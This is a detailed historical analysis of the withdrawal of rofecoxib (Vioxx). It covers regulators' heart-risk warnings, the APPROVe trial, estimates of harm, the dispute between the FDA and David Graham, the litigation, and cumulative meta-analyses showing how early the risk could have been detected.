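Shortly before Merck withdrew rofecoxib, Germany's regulator, the BfArM, reaffirmed that the benefits of rofecoxib and several related drugs outweighed their risks, according to *Rofecoxib (Vioxx®) vom Markt genommen* (2004), a report in Der Arzneimittelbrief, an independent German drug bulletin. The BfArM issued its notice in cooperation with the European Commission and referred to several new warnings, so it was probably passing on the outcome of the European review rather than making its own assessment. If so, the notice should not count as another independent opinion in the drug's favour.

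Health Canada issued an advisory in 2002 with preliminary information from VIGOR about an increased heart risk. It later added VIGOR's findings to the label, with advice to use Vioxx cautiously in patients with a history of heart disease. From then on, the agency monitored all COX-2 inhibitors for stomach and heart problems, according to CMAJ (2004). If that monitoring relied on doctors' reports, it had little chance of detecting extra heart attacks.

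Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), warned doctors in its side-effects bulletin in October 2003. The Japanese version of the TGA's later summary describes growing evidence of heart and stroke risk at doses of 25 mg a day or more. Since 25 mg was the normal dose for arthritis in Australia, that warning would have covered ordinary patients, which a warning about the 50 mg dose in VIGOR did not. But the translation may have changed "more than 25 mg" to "25 mg or more", in which case the warning would have applied only to patients who exceeded the usual dose.

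The descriptions of the Canadian and Australian warnings come from announcements the two agencies made on the day of the withdrawal. Both agencies had an interest in showing that they had already alerted doctors, so the original warnings may have been less forceful than described.

### What the warnings told doctors

| Regulator | Date | Conclusion about the heart | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | April 2002 | Significance of the heart data unknown | Data and caution under "Precautions"; advice against long-term use of 50 mg |
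| Canada | 2002 | Increased risk, on preliminary information | Advisory, then a label change urging caution in heart patients |
| Australia | October 2003 | Growing evidence of risk, apparently from 25 mg a day | Warning in a bulletin for doctors |
| European Union | November 2003 | "Distinct trend" towards more risk than naproxen; overall balance favourable | Warning on all COX-2 inhibitors; no new contraindication |
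| United Kingdom | Reviews from 2000 | No protective effect; further clotting risk not established | Changes to the label and patient leaflet |
| Germany | 2004 | Overall balance still positive | Notice reaffirming the balance, alongside new warnings |

Regulators could report that patients had more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen, add that rofecoxib does not protect the heart as aspirin does, or tell doctors plainly that rofecoxib might cause heart attacks. The American label included the VIGOR figures and, as Singh quoted it, the statement that Vioxx "is not a substitute for aspirin for cardiovascular prophylaxis" (preventing heart disease).

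The European warning contained a very similar sentence but did not mention VIGOR's heart attacks. It advised caution in heart patients because COX-2 inhibitors do not act on platelets. The later section on pharmacology explained that these drugs reduce prostacyclin without affecting thromboxane, the mechanism by which they might cause clots. The committee added that the clinical relevance had not been established.

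Singh ridiculed the sentence about aspirin. He asked the senators whether any doctor had ever prescribed Vioxx to prevent heart attacks, and suggested that the label might as well have said the drug did not treat brain cancer. This is a little unfair, because the sentence could help to keep patients from stopping aspirin when they started a new painkiller. But it also made the heart problem look like a lack of protection that a doctor could fix by prescribing aspirin. If Vioxx itself promoted clots, aspirin might not be enough, and no trial had tested whether it was.

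Shortly after the withdrawal, Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom (2004) wrote in *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* that regulators in Australia and overseas had been "prepared to accept" that naproxen was protective and rofecoxib was not toxic. That describes the British position fairly well, but not the FDA's. The FDA's own reviewer had found the naproxen explanation unsupported, and its warning letter had criticised Merck for relying on it. Woodcock likewise told PBS that the agency had "remained skeptical" until it had definitive data. Yet this scepticism made little practical difference. American and European doctors received much the same advice, to be careful with heart patients and not to treat the drug as a replacement for aspirin.

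### Who could have demanded a trial

Topol wrote in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that the FDA did not ask Merck for an appropriate trial, and Singh told the Senate the same. In its published conclusions, the European committee did not require such a trial for rofecoxib to stay on the market. Canada described its follow-up as monitoring, and in Australia Langton and colleagues regretted that nobody had set up a system to investigate the risk further.

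A lack of legal power partly explains the FDA's response. American law at the time gave the agency no general authority to order a new safety trial of a drug already on sale or to dictate the wording of its label. It could negotiate with the company or begin proceedings to withdraw approval, a drastic step over a result that had two possible explanations. At the Senate hearing, Psaty called for a system that would let the FDA require timely label changes and new studies.

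But the FDA had some leverage in 2001 and early 2002, because Merck wanted a milder stomach warning and approval for rheumatoid arthritis. The agency could have withheld either until Merck committed to a heart trial. Berman believes that a firmer recommendation from the advisory committee would have allowed the FDA to do this. A longer dispute would have kept VIGOR's heart data off the label for longer, while Vioxx stayed on sale for osteoarthritis. The FDA could have reduced that delay by settling the heart wording first and withholding only the rheumatoid arthritis approval.

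The European committee had more leverage because France had asked it to consider suspending or withdrawing the licences. It could have recommended suspension unless the manufacturers agreed to test the heart risk properly. It gave up that leverage when it judged that the drugs' benefits outweighed their risks.

Merck planned a study of heart risk, which its own account presents as a company decision. After announcing in December 2001 that it would run such studies, Merck considered comparing rofecoxib with an older NSAID in arthritis patients, but chose a placebo comparison because that could show whether the drug itself caused harm. It first thought of enrolling people with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. It decided against this because those patients were too unstable and would all need aspirin, which might hide a clotting effect, and because the results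 might not apply to ordinary arthritis patients.

In 2002 Merck decided instead to combine the heart results of several placebo-controlled trials that tested whether rofecoxib could prevent other diseases. This design would have avoided VIGOR's central ambiguity. But the analysis had to wait for trials that Merck was running for other reasons, and millions of people would keep taking the drug in the meantime.

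In CMAJ in 2002, the Canadian drug researcher James Wright argued that continued licensing of COX-2 inhibitors "should be dependent on demonstrating they are safe". He favoured randomised trials against an older NSAID such as ibuprofen. Like VIGOR, such a trial would have had no placebo group, but it would have shown which of two painkillers was safer for arthritis patients' hearts. Merck would also have found it much harder to attribute a bad result to a protective effect of ibuprofen than to one of naproxen.

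## The 2004 trial and the worldwide withdrawal

The trial that led to the withdrawal of Vioxx was APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx). It tested whether rofecoxib could stop growths in the bowel from coming back, which would have given Merck a new use for the drug. Because the participants did not need long-term pain relief, researchers could give half of them a placebo for three years, a comparison that VIGOR had lacked.

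### A trial to prevent polyps

Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported the heart results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (2005). Between February 2000 and November 2001, the researchers enrolled 2,586 people at 108 centres in 29 countries. All had recently had an adenoma removed. Adenomas are bowel polyps that can turn into cancer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,287 people to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and 1,299 to placebo. Their average age was 59. The organisers had also planned a third group on 50 mg, to compare VIGOR's dose with a placebo, but they dropped it after assigning 26 patients.

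As in VIGOR, the researchers excluded people with a recent heart attack or stroke and, at first, aspirin users. After VIGOR they admitted people on low-dose aspirin, but limited them to a fifth of participants because aspirin might itself prevent polyps.

Merck paid for the trial, held the data and employed five of the paper's twelve authors. The safety board's four voting members included Marvin Konstam, first author of the pooled analysis that had credited naproxen with protecting the heart, and David Bjorkman, who had sat on VIGOR's board. A Merck statistician attended without a vote. Despite these ties, the board recommended stopping the trial. Unlike VIGOR's board, it could not attribute the difference to a comparison drug that protected the heart.

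### Twice the rate of clots

The table gives the final published counts. Notices from autumn 2004 list 45 and 25 thrombotic events instead of 46 and 26. Rates are per 100 patient-years.

| Outcome | Rofecoxib: patients (rate) | Placebo: patients (rate) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed thrombotic events | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |
| Events affecting the heart | 31 (1.01) | 12 (0.36) | 2.80 (1.44 to 5.45) |
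| Strokes and mini-strokes | 15 (0.49) | 7 (0.21) | 2.32 (0.89 to 6.74) |
| Thrombotic events, months 0 to 18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Thrombotic events, months 19 to 36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |
| Heart failure and fluid on the lungs | 17 (0.6) | 4 (0.1) | 4.61 (1.50 to 18.83) |

For one patient the added risk was small:

extra thrombotic events: 1.50 − 0.78 = 0.72 per 100 patient-years

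treatment time per extra event: 100 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 139 years

The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.19 to 1.25 events per 100 patient-years, so the true figure could be anywhere from one extra event in about 530 years of treatment to one in 80. Even the low end would mean thousands of extra events among the millions of people who took the drug.

Heart attacks accounted for much of the difference, with 21 on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo. Ten people died in each group. The risk did not differ significantly between people who took low-dose aspirin and those who did not. The trial had so few events that it could easily have missed such a difference, but its results did not support the regulators' advice that heart patients on the drug should also take aspirin.

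Polyps came back in 41 percent of patients on rofecoxib and 55 percent of those on placebo, according to the review *Protective Effects of Long-Term Usage of Cyclo-Oxygenase-2 Inhibitors on Colorectal Cancer*. Without the heart results, Merck would probably have had a case for using the drug to prevent polyps.

### The 18-month claim

Merck announced that the extra risk began only after 18 months of continuous treatment. Most people took Vioxx for much less time than that, so if the claim was true, few users had been in danger. It would also explain why shorter trials had found no extra risk.

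The data were compatible with a doubling of risk from the start, since the confidence interval for the first 18 months reaches 2.15. The two halves of the trial look different in the table, but most of the later gap came from the placebo group, whose rate fell from 1.13 to 0.38, while the rate on rofecoxib rose only from 1.33 to 1.71. Rofecoxib can hardly have caused the fall in the placebo group, and some of that fall was probably luck.

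Bresalier and colleagues chose the 18-month dividing line after seeing the results. They supported it with a test of whether the relative risk had changed over time, and reported a P value of 0.01, meaning that if the relative risk were constant, chance would produce an apparent change at least that large in about one in a hundred trials. In 2006 Merck disclosed that the test had used time itself, not the logarithm of time as described in the paper. The test described in the paper gave a P value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction that withdrew the statements about 18 months.

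A P value of 0.07 does not show that the risk was constant either. Better evidence came from following participants after they stopped treatment, since the first paper had counted events only up to 14 days after the last dose. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports that researchers obtained at least some of this follow-up data for 84 percent of participants. They counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular or unknown causes on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73). The ratio did not change substantially over time. They concluded that the data were compatible with a risk that began early and lasted for a year after treatment ended.

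Other harms certainly appeared early. Blood pressure was higher on rofecoxib within four weeks, and the curves for heart failure separated at about five months. Gurkirpal Singh had already rejected the 18-month claim at the Senate hearing in November 2004, pointing out that the excess of heart attacks in VIGOR appeared after about six weeks.

### The last week of September

On 22 September 2004, managers from the FDA's drug approval and drug safety offices met to discuss Vioxx. David Graham, the agency scientist who had studied Californian health records, was there. He recalled in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that none of the managers thought there was a safety issue to deal with, and that one called his study "a scientific rumor".

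The next evening, an outside investigator called Merck to say that APPROVe's safety board wanted to end the trial. Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, told CNN (2004) that this was the first time the company had a confirmed risk compared with placebo. That is true of confirmed clots, but in 2001 Merck's own statistician had found a threefold increase in deaths compared with placebo.

The data reached Merck on the morning of Friday 24 September. Peter Kim, the head of its laboratories, called Gilmartin that afternoon, according to Gilmartin's testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). The company then checked the result and debated what to do.

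According to Kweder's written *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.* (2004), Merck contacted the FDA on Monday 27 September to ask for a meeting, and on Tuesday it showed officials the data and told them it was withdrawing the drug. In her spoken testimony, Kweder said that Merck had already announced its decision in Monday's call. In both accounts, Merck decided to withdraw the drug before the FDA examined the results.

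Vioxx stayed on sale until Thursday 30 September 2004, when Merck announced its worldwide withdrawal and ended the APPROVe trial about two months early. About two million people were taking the drug. Regulators in Britain, Canada and Australia told doctors the same day, and FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib)* (2004) described a "voluntary withdrawal" by the company. Graham also gave his supervisors the first draft of his full report that day.

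No regulator had ordered the withdrawal. Gilmartin told the senators that Merck believed it could have kept selling Vioxx with a new label, but that other treatments were available and the data raised too many questions. Merck had obvious reasons to present the decision as a matter of conscience, and it also faced the prospect of defending, in court and to doctors, a drug that now had a proven risk. Still, it voluntarily gave up a product with $2.5 billion in annual sales within a week of seeing the data.

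The FDA claimed some of the credit. Kweder attributed the findings in a statement to the agency's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". The FDA did discuss how Merck would monitor heart risk in APPROVe and other trials, but it did not prompt APPROVe itself, which was set up to study polyps and began enrolling patients a month before Merck received VIGOR's results.

### How many people did Vioxx harm?

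Nobody can count the victims directly, because a heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other. Researchers estimate the total by multiplying the number of people exposed by an assumed extra risk, so the result depends heavily on their assumptions.

Graham made the best-known estimate for the United States. In a report that the FDA posted on 2 November 2004, he used the risks from his study of health records to estimate that there had been nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. He told the Senate that this estimate was extremely conservative. Using the risks from Merck's own trials, he arrived at 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases. He thought that 30 to 40 percent of those people had probably died, which would mean roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

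The larger estimate starts from 106.7 million American prescriptions, 17.6 percent of them for more than 25 mg a day. It takes a relative risk of 5 for the high dose, from VIGOR, and 2 for the standard dose, from APPROVe. For the rate of heart attacks without the drug, it uses 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 people a year, from other studies of painkiller users. Graham's range implies about 7.3 million patient-years of treatment, or 25 days per prescription:

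average added risk, as a multiple of the normal rate: 0.176 × (5 − 1) + 0.824 × (2 − 1) ≈ 1.53

low estimate: 7.3 million × 0.0079 × 1.53 ≈ 88,000

high estimate: 7.3 million × 0.0124 × 1.53 ≈ 138,000

High-dose patients account for nearly half of the total, although they filled fewer than a fifth of the prescriptions. Their share depends on VIGOR's uncertain estimate that the high dose carried five times the risk of naproxen, not placebo. If the high dose only doubled the risk, as the standard dose did, the range would fall to about 58,000 to 91,000.

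The assumed normal rate is also open to question. In APPROVe, people on placebo had fewer than 3 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, about a third of Graham's lower figure. Multiplying 7.3 million patient-years by APPROVe's absolute difference gives a rough check that avoids both problems:

7.3 million × 0.0072 ≈ 53,000 extra thrombotic events

The confidence interval around that figure runs from about 14,000 to 91,000. The figure covers more kinds of clot than Graham counted, so the number of heart attacks would be lower. But many Vioxx users were older and sicker than APPROVe's participants, and some took twice the dose, which would raise the number. Both methods assume that the risk began with the first prescription. If Merck had been right that it began only after 18 months, the true toll would be far smaller than either estimate.

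The cardiologist Eric Topol published a different calculation in *Failing the Public Health*, and Graham and Senator Charles Grassley both quoted him as putting the toll at up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes. Topol based his argument on APPROVe, where about 16 more patients per 1,000 had an event on rofecoxib than on placebo. But those events built up over an average of more than two years, so applying the same excess to everyone who ever took the drug would exaggerate the harm. Topol also described the trial's patients as free of known cardiovascular disease, when 8 or 9 percent had a history of it, which somewhat weakens his argument that ordinary users faced an even higher risk.

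Kweder objected that Graham's figures came from a mathematical model and were "not real deaths", and that cardiovascular deaths had not risen in VIGOR. She also wanted to weigh the stomach complications that Vioxx prevented against the heart attacks. Her point about deaths has some force, because the extra heart attacks in both VIGOR and APPROVe were mostly not fatal, and Graham based his death toll on what usually happens to people who have heart attacks. But both trials were too small to measure a difference in deaths precisely, and every estimate of this kind uses a model.

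Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, called all the estimates of how many people Vioxx had harmed "speculation". When Senator Charles Grassley asked for Merck's own estimate, Gilmartin declined to give one, saying that the trial had shown an increased risk only after 18 months of use and that the risk to any one person was low. But even a low individual risk can harm many people when a drug is so widely used. An estimate in the tens of thousands for the United States seems reasonable, but a more precise figure does not.

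### Graham and the FDA

The Senate Finance Committee, chaired by Grassley, heard Graham, Kweder, Gilmartin and two outside doctors on 18 November 2004. Graham said that the FDA "as currently configured, is incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx". He compared the toll to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years.

He first blamed the agency's structure. The office that approved a drug also decided what to do if the drug later proved dangerous, so taking action meant admitting its own mistake. His office, Drug Safety, could only try to persuade the approving office. He also blamed the FDA for treating a drug as safe until somebody showed with 95 percent certainty that it was not, which he likened to calling a gun unloaded when 90 of its 100 chambers held bullets.

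The structural complaint fits the Vioxx case better than the statistical one. VIGOR's excess of heart attacks had passed the 95 percent test in 2000. The FDA held back because it was unsure whether rofecoxib or naproxen had caused the difference, and a looser threshold would not have removed that doubt. Graham's gun analogy also misdescribes the test as giving the probability that the drug is dangerous, when it measures how surprising the data would be if the drug were harmless.

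On 11 August 2004, Graham showed his supervisors a draft poster on his Californian study. The draft concluded that nobody should prescribe or use high-dose Vioxx. He testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and in effect threatened to stop him from presenting the poster at a conference in France.

E-mails support much of Graham's account. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*, a digest of press reports from October 2004, quotes several. Anne Trontell, a manager in Graham's office, wanted Merck warned before the results became public and called his recommendation "unnecessary and particularly problematic." John Jenkins, who ran the Office of New Drugs, objected that the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning and proposed milder wording. Graham answered that he had gone as far as he could without compromising his conclusions.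 The version he presented said the evidence cast "serious doubt" on the safety of doses above 25 mg.

The FDA replied that this was ordinary scientific review. Kweder said that colleagues had questioned the study's design and statistics, that the label already advised against long-term use of the high dose, and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily. Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, called the accusation of silencing "baloney" and complained that Graham had missed his deadlines.

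Graham presented his findings and spoke to the press about them, so "silenced" is too strong a word. But Jenkins's objection was about the agency's plans. Whether a finding conflicts with those plans has no bearing on whether it is true, so that part of the exchange is hard to describe as a review of the science.

The dispute grew more hostile after the hearing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA's Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public*, an advocacy group's account, reports that Galson dismissed Graham's research as "junk science" and contacted editors at *The Lancet*, which was considering the study. It also says that senior FDA officials made anonymous calls to the organisation protecting Graham as a whistleblower, trying to discredit him. *The Lancet* published the study in early 2005.

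Kweder defended both the FDA and Merck at the hearing. She said the company had acted responsibly throughout, though she agreed that the label change had taken unusually long. Grassley pressed Gilmartin about a Merck-sponsored study of health records, which had reportedly found a 35 percent higher risk of acute heart problems on Vioxx by November 2003. Gilmartin said he did not know its results.

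### Could the drug come back?

By early 2005, rofecoxib no longer looked like the only COX-2 inhibitor with a heart risk. Bresalier and colleagues' paper on rofecoxib appeared alongside one of the valdecoxib trials in bypass patients and a trial in which celecoxib had raised the risk of serious heart events by a factor of 2.3. If the whole class carried a risk, it was less obvious why only rofecoxib should be off the market.

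In February 2005, all 32 outside advisers on a joint FDA panel agreed that rofecoxib increased the risk of heart attack and stroke, but they voted 17 to 15 that its benefits could still justify selling it. They backed celecoxib by 31 to 1 and valdecoxib by 17 to 13, with two abstentions. Supporters of rofecoxib pointed to its proven advantage for the stomach and to patients whom no other painkiller helped, and many wanted severe warnings and limits on advertising. Opponents thought it was the riskiest of the three drugs and unnecessary because alternatives existed.

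The *New York Times* then reported that ten of the advisers had consulted for the drugs' makers. Those ten had voted 9 to 1 for rofecoxib. Without them, the panel would have rejected it by 14 to 8. The narrow majority is therefore a poor guide to what disinterested experts thought. Money may not have changed any votes, though, since companies may hire experts who already like their drugs.

A Canadian panel was more favourable, with 12 of its 13 members voting in the summer of 2005 to let rofecoxib return with restrictions. They judged that its heart risk was similar to that of many older NSAIDs and that some patients would benefit from having the choice. These votes make Gilmartin's remark about a new label more believable. If Merck had asked to keep Vioxx on sale in September 2004, at least some regulators might well have agreed.

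Merck had told the American panel that it might consider bringing the drug back, but it never did. By then thousands of former patients were suing.

### The lawsuits

Merck's shares lost more than a quarter of their value on the day of the withdrawal. In August 2005, a Texas jury awarded $253 million to Carol Ernst, whose husband had died while taking Vioxx. State law cut the award to about $26 million, and an appeals court overturned it in 2008. Merck fought the early cases one by one and won most of those that reached a jury.

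The company's success did not mean that Vioxx was safe. A claimant usually has to show that the drug more likely than not caused one particular heart attack. If a drug multiplies the risk by 1.92, as in APPROVe, the share of users' events that it causes is:

(1.92 − 1) ÷ 1.92 ≈ 48 percent

That is just under half. For heart attacks alone, the share was about 60 percent by APPROVe's counts, but with a wide margin of error. If a claimant smoked or had high blood pressure, Merck could also offer that as another explanation. A drug can therefore cause tens of thousands of heart attacks even though few of the victims can prove that it caused theirs. In Australia, Graeme Peterson won damages in a class action in 2010 but lost them on appeal the next year, because the court could not rule out his other risk factors as the cause.

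Merck settled most of the American claims in November 2007 for $4.85 billion, without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to pay the US authorities $950 million and pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The deal also settled civil allegations, which Merck did not admit, that it had misled people about the drug's heart safety. In 2016 it agreed to pay $830 million to shareholders who accused it of hiding the risk. The three settlements total about $6.6 billion before legal costs, equal to between two and three years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 level.

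The lawsuits also forced Merck to hand over internal documents, which the courts at first kept largely confidential. Some became public through the Senate hearing. Grassley's committee had obtained them from Merck and other parties to the litigation, and printed 69 exhibits, about 750 pages in all. Others emerged at trial or through the lawyers' experts. They included the memo about VIGOR's three missing heart attacks and the 2001 analysis of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. Regulators had reviewed Vioxx for years without seeing much of this material, and most of it reached the public only after Merck withdrew the drug.

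## How early the risk could have been detected

By March 2000, the VIGOR trial had given regulators reason to suspect a problem with rofecoxib (Vioxx), but they lacked evidence that the drug itself caused the heart attacks. While Vioxx was on sale, outside researchers looked for that evidence in trial reports, FDA files and health records. Since the withdrawal, others have reanalyzed the data in the order it arrived to find out when an analyst could have detected the harm. Most of their dates fall between late 2000 and 2002, though the earliest ones rest on weak comparisons.

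### A borrowed placebo group

VIGOR had no placebo group, so three cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic used one from other research. Their paper, *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, 2001), lists no sponsor. They searched for trials published up to February 2001 and read what the manufacturers had sent the FDA. They found four trials that reported heart problems: VIGOR; CLASS, a celecoxib trial with about 8,000 patients; and Studies 085 and 090, two short trials of low-dose rofecoxib.

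For their placebo group they used 23,407 people who had taken dummy pills in four trials of aspirin. These people had 0.52 heart attacks per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.74 on rofecoxib in VIGOR and 0.80 on celecoxib in CLASS. Both differences were statistically significant. But the same comparison also works for naproxen, using VIGOR's full count:

rofecoxib against the borrowed placebo group: 0.74 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.4

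naproxen against the borrowed placebo group: 0.15 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.3

If the comparison is taken at face value, rofecoxib raised the risk of a heart attack by about 40 percent and naproxen cut it by about 70 percent, so Merck would have been mostly right to credit naproxen for the difference between the two drugs. More likely, the naproxen group had few heart attacks by chance, or the two sets of patients were too different to compare. VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises that risk, and the cardiologists acknowledged that this made the comparison difficult.

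The two low-dose trials provided little evidence about the risk. Patients on rofecoxib took 12.5 mg a day, a quarter of VIGOR's dose, for about six weeks. Across both trials, 7 of 814 patients on rofecoxib had a serious heart or circulation problem, compared with 1 of 404 on placebo. The relative risk is 3.5, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 28.

The blood pressure results in VIGOR also deserved more attention than they got. Systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) rose by an average of 4.6 mm Hg on rofecoxib and 1.0 mm Hg on naproxen. Naproxen's effect on platelets could not explain that difference, and higher blood pressure causes heart attacks and strokes.

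A Relias Media commentary found no reason for doctors to change how they used the drugs. In November 2001, Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol replied to another critic in *We defend our data and suggest caution*. They conceded that rheumatoid arthritis raises heart risk but pointed out that every patient in VIGOR had it. This supports the comparison between rofecoxib and naproxen but not the comparison with the aspirin trials, which was the only part of the analysis that tried to avoid the naproxen problem. They had a stronger case for requesting a trial designed to measure heart risk.

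### Health records while the drug was on sale

Wayne Ray and colleagues used Tennessee records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to compare heart disease in people who did and did not take NSAIDs. According to *A Modern Day Faustus* (2002), a commentary for doctors, the study covered 10,298 person-years on COX-2 inhibitors, 37,423 on ibuprofen or naproxen, and 237,975 without NSAIDs. The results suggested a higher risk of serious heart disease at high doses of rofecoxib (more than 25 mg a day). American public agencies, including the FDA, paid for the work.

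In a 2003 study of older people in Ontario, Muhammad Mamdani and colleagues, funded by Canada's public health research agency, found no increase in heart risk with Vioxx. But they did not look at high doses separately, so their result does not contradict Ray's.

In 2004 Daniel Solomon and colleagues published a study of more than 54,000 older Americans. They compared rofecoxib with both celecoxib and no NSAID, and found a higher risk of heart attack on rofecoxib, especially at high doses. Merck had helped pay for the study. According to Karha and Topol, the company dismissed the health-record studies as flawed.

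David Graham's study, which the FDA helped to fund, was the largest. It used records from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan, on 1.4 million people who had used an NSAID between 1999 and 2001. Among them, 8,143 had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death. Graham and colleagues matched these cases with 31,496 people of the same age and sex who had neither, and compared how many in each group were taking each drug. This comparison gives an odds ratio, which is close to a relative risk when the illness is rare.

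| Rofecoxib dose | Users among cases / controls | Odds ratio against celecoxib (95% interval) | Odds ratio against past NSAID use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg a day or less | 58 / 188 | 1.47 (0.99 to 2.17) | 1.23 (0.89 to 1.71) |
| More than 25 mg a day | 10 / 8 | 3.58 (1.27 to 10.11) | 3.00 (1.09 to 8.31) |
| All doses | 68 / 196 | 1.59 (1.10 to 2.32) | 1.34 (0.98 to 1.82) |

The threefold risk at high doses rests on only 18 people who were taking them, so the intervals are wide. The comparison with celecoxib depends on statistical adjustment. Celecoxib users had more heart disease to begin with, and correcting for this raised the ratio for all doses from 1.32 to 1.59. The study overstated the danger of rofecoxib if this correction went too far, but understated it if celecoxib itself harmed the heart, as later trials suggested.

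The same records could also be used to check Merck's explanation of VIGOR, that naproxen had protected the heart. People taking naproxen had 1.14 times the heart risk of past NSAID users (1.00 to 1.30), so Graham and colleagues saw no sign of protection.

Even large non-randomized studies struggle to separate a drug's effect from its users' existing risk. *Risk of Bias in Systematic Reviews of Non-Randomized Studies of Adverse Cardiovascular* lists a British study from 2005 in which the odds ratio was 1.32 for rofecoxib, 1.27 for naproxen and 1.24 for ibuprofen. These results could mean that all three drugs carry a similar risk or that people who need painkillers have more heart attacks anyway, and a regulator who demanded certainty could cite such ambiguity as a reason to wait.

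Graham's data ended in December 2001, but *The Lancet* did not publish the study until January 2005 (HealthDay, 2005). On 7 September 2004, three weeks before the withdrawal, Merck faxed Australian doctors a letter reassuring them that rofecoxib was safe for the heart, according to Langton and colleagues.

### Adding up the trials in order

A cumulative meta-analysis recalculates the average result of a set of trials each time a new trial is added, whereas an ordinary meta-analysis usually pools them once, at the end. The analyst adds the trials in the order in which their results became available, giving more weight to those with more events. The successive averages show what anyone keeping a running total would have known at each date.

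Suppose three trials, each with equal groups, find 4 heart attacks against 2, then 6 against 3, then 20 against 10. The relative risk is 2 every time, and no trial is statistically significant alone:

after one trial: 2.0 (0.4 to 10.9)

after two trials: 2.0 (0.7 to 5.9)

after three trials: 2.0 (1.1 to 3.7)

The estimate never moves, but by the third trial the interval excludes 1. Someone who judged each trial separately would have dismissed all three.

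*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, published five weeks after the withdrawal, pooled 18 trials in patients with arthritis or back pain. Merck had sponsored all the trials, and the Swiss National Science Foundation paid for the analysis. Jüni and colleagues counted heart attacks and dated each trial by when its safety data first reached the FDA, a major conference or a journal. Where a published paper and the FDA's files disagreed, they used the FDA's figures.

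| Point in the running total | Patients | Heart attacks | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | 0.855 |
| With VIGOR added | 13,269 | 40 | 0.070 |
| With Study 090 added | 14,247 | 44 | 0.034 |
| End of 2000 | 20,742 | 52 | 0.010 |
| Last data, October 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 0.007 |

At the end of 2000 the relative risk was 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33), and it barely changed afterwards. The pooled result first became statistically significant when Study 090 was added. The FDA's statistician had set this small trial aside as too weak to assess heart safety, which was true of the trial alone, but it still added evidence to the pooled result.

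Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn rofecoxib several years earlier. Their evidence is less decisive, mainly because they pooled three kinds of comparison. The relative risk of heart attack was 2.93 against naproxen (1.36 to 6.33), 1.55 against other NSAIDs (0.55 to 4.36) and 1.04 against placebo (0.34 to 3.12). This pattern fits Merck's explanation that naproxen protects the heart. The researchers replied that chance could account for the pattern, since the three figures did not differ significantly (P = 0.41). But with 64 heart attacks in total, their test had little power to detect a real difference.

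Their better answer was the modest protection, about 14 percent, that they had found in observational studies of naproxen. Allowing for that, rofecoxib still looks harmful in the naproxen trials:

2.93 × 0.86 ≈ 2.5 (about 1.2 to 5.4)

Who paid made a difference here too, because the studies that Merck had funded found more protection from naproxen than the others did.

The size of the estimated risk also depended on which outcome was counted. The final relative risk was 2.24 for heart attacks alone and 1.02 for strokes alone. It was 1.55 (1.05 to 2.29) for the broader outcome in Merck's own pooled analysis, which added strokes and vascular deaths to heart attacks. Jüni and colleagues argued that a broad outcome dilutes a harm confined to the heart. The increase was statistically significant for the broader outcome too, so the finding did not depend on counting only heart attacks, though a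 sceptic could object that they knew from VIGOR where the excess lay before they chose what to count.

They studied only painful conditions and lacked the full safety data, so they also left out the Alzheimer's trials. Those trials were Merck's best evidence that rofecoxib caused no more confirmed clots than placebo. A regulator adding up every trial in 2000 would have had to include them, and would have found the comparison with placebo reassuring.

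Another objection to any running total is that each new calculation raises the probability of a false alarm. If an analyst tests a harmless drug five times at evenly spaced intervals, using the ordinary threshold of 0.05, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. After ten tests it is about 19 percent. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold, roughly 0.016 for each of five planned tests. The p-value for the end of 2000 is below that threshold, so the result of Jüni and colleagues remains statistically significant after allowing for repeated testing.

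The trials obscured how many heart attacks rofecoxib could cause because they enrolled patients at low risk. The median rate in their control groups was 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 11.6 among the Tennessee patients. If rofecoxib multiplied both rates by 2.24, it would cause one extra heart attack for every 556 trial patients treated for a year, but one for every 70 Tennessee patients.

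### Placebo trials from the court files

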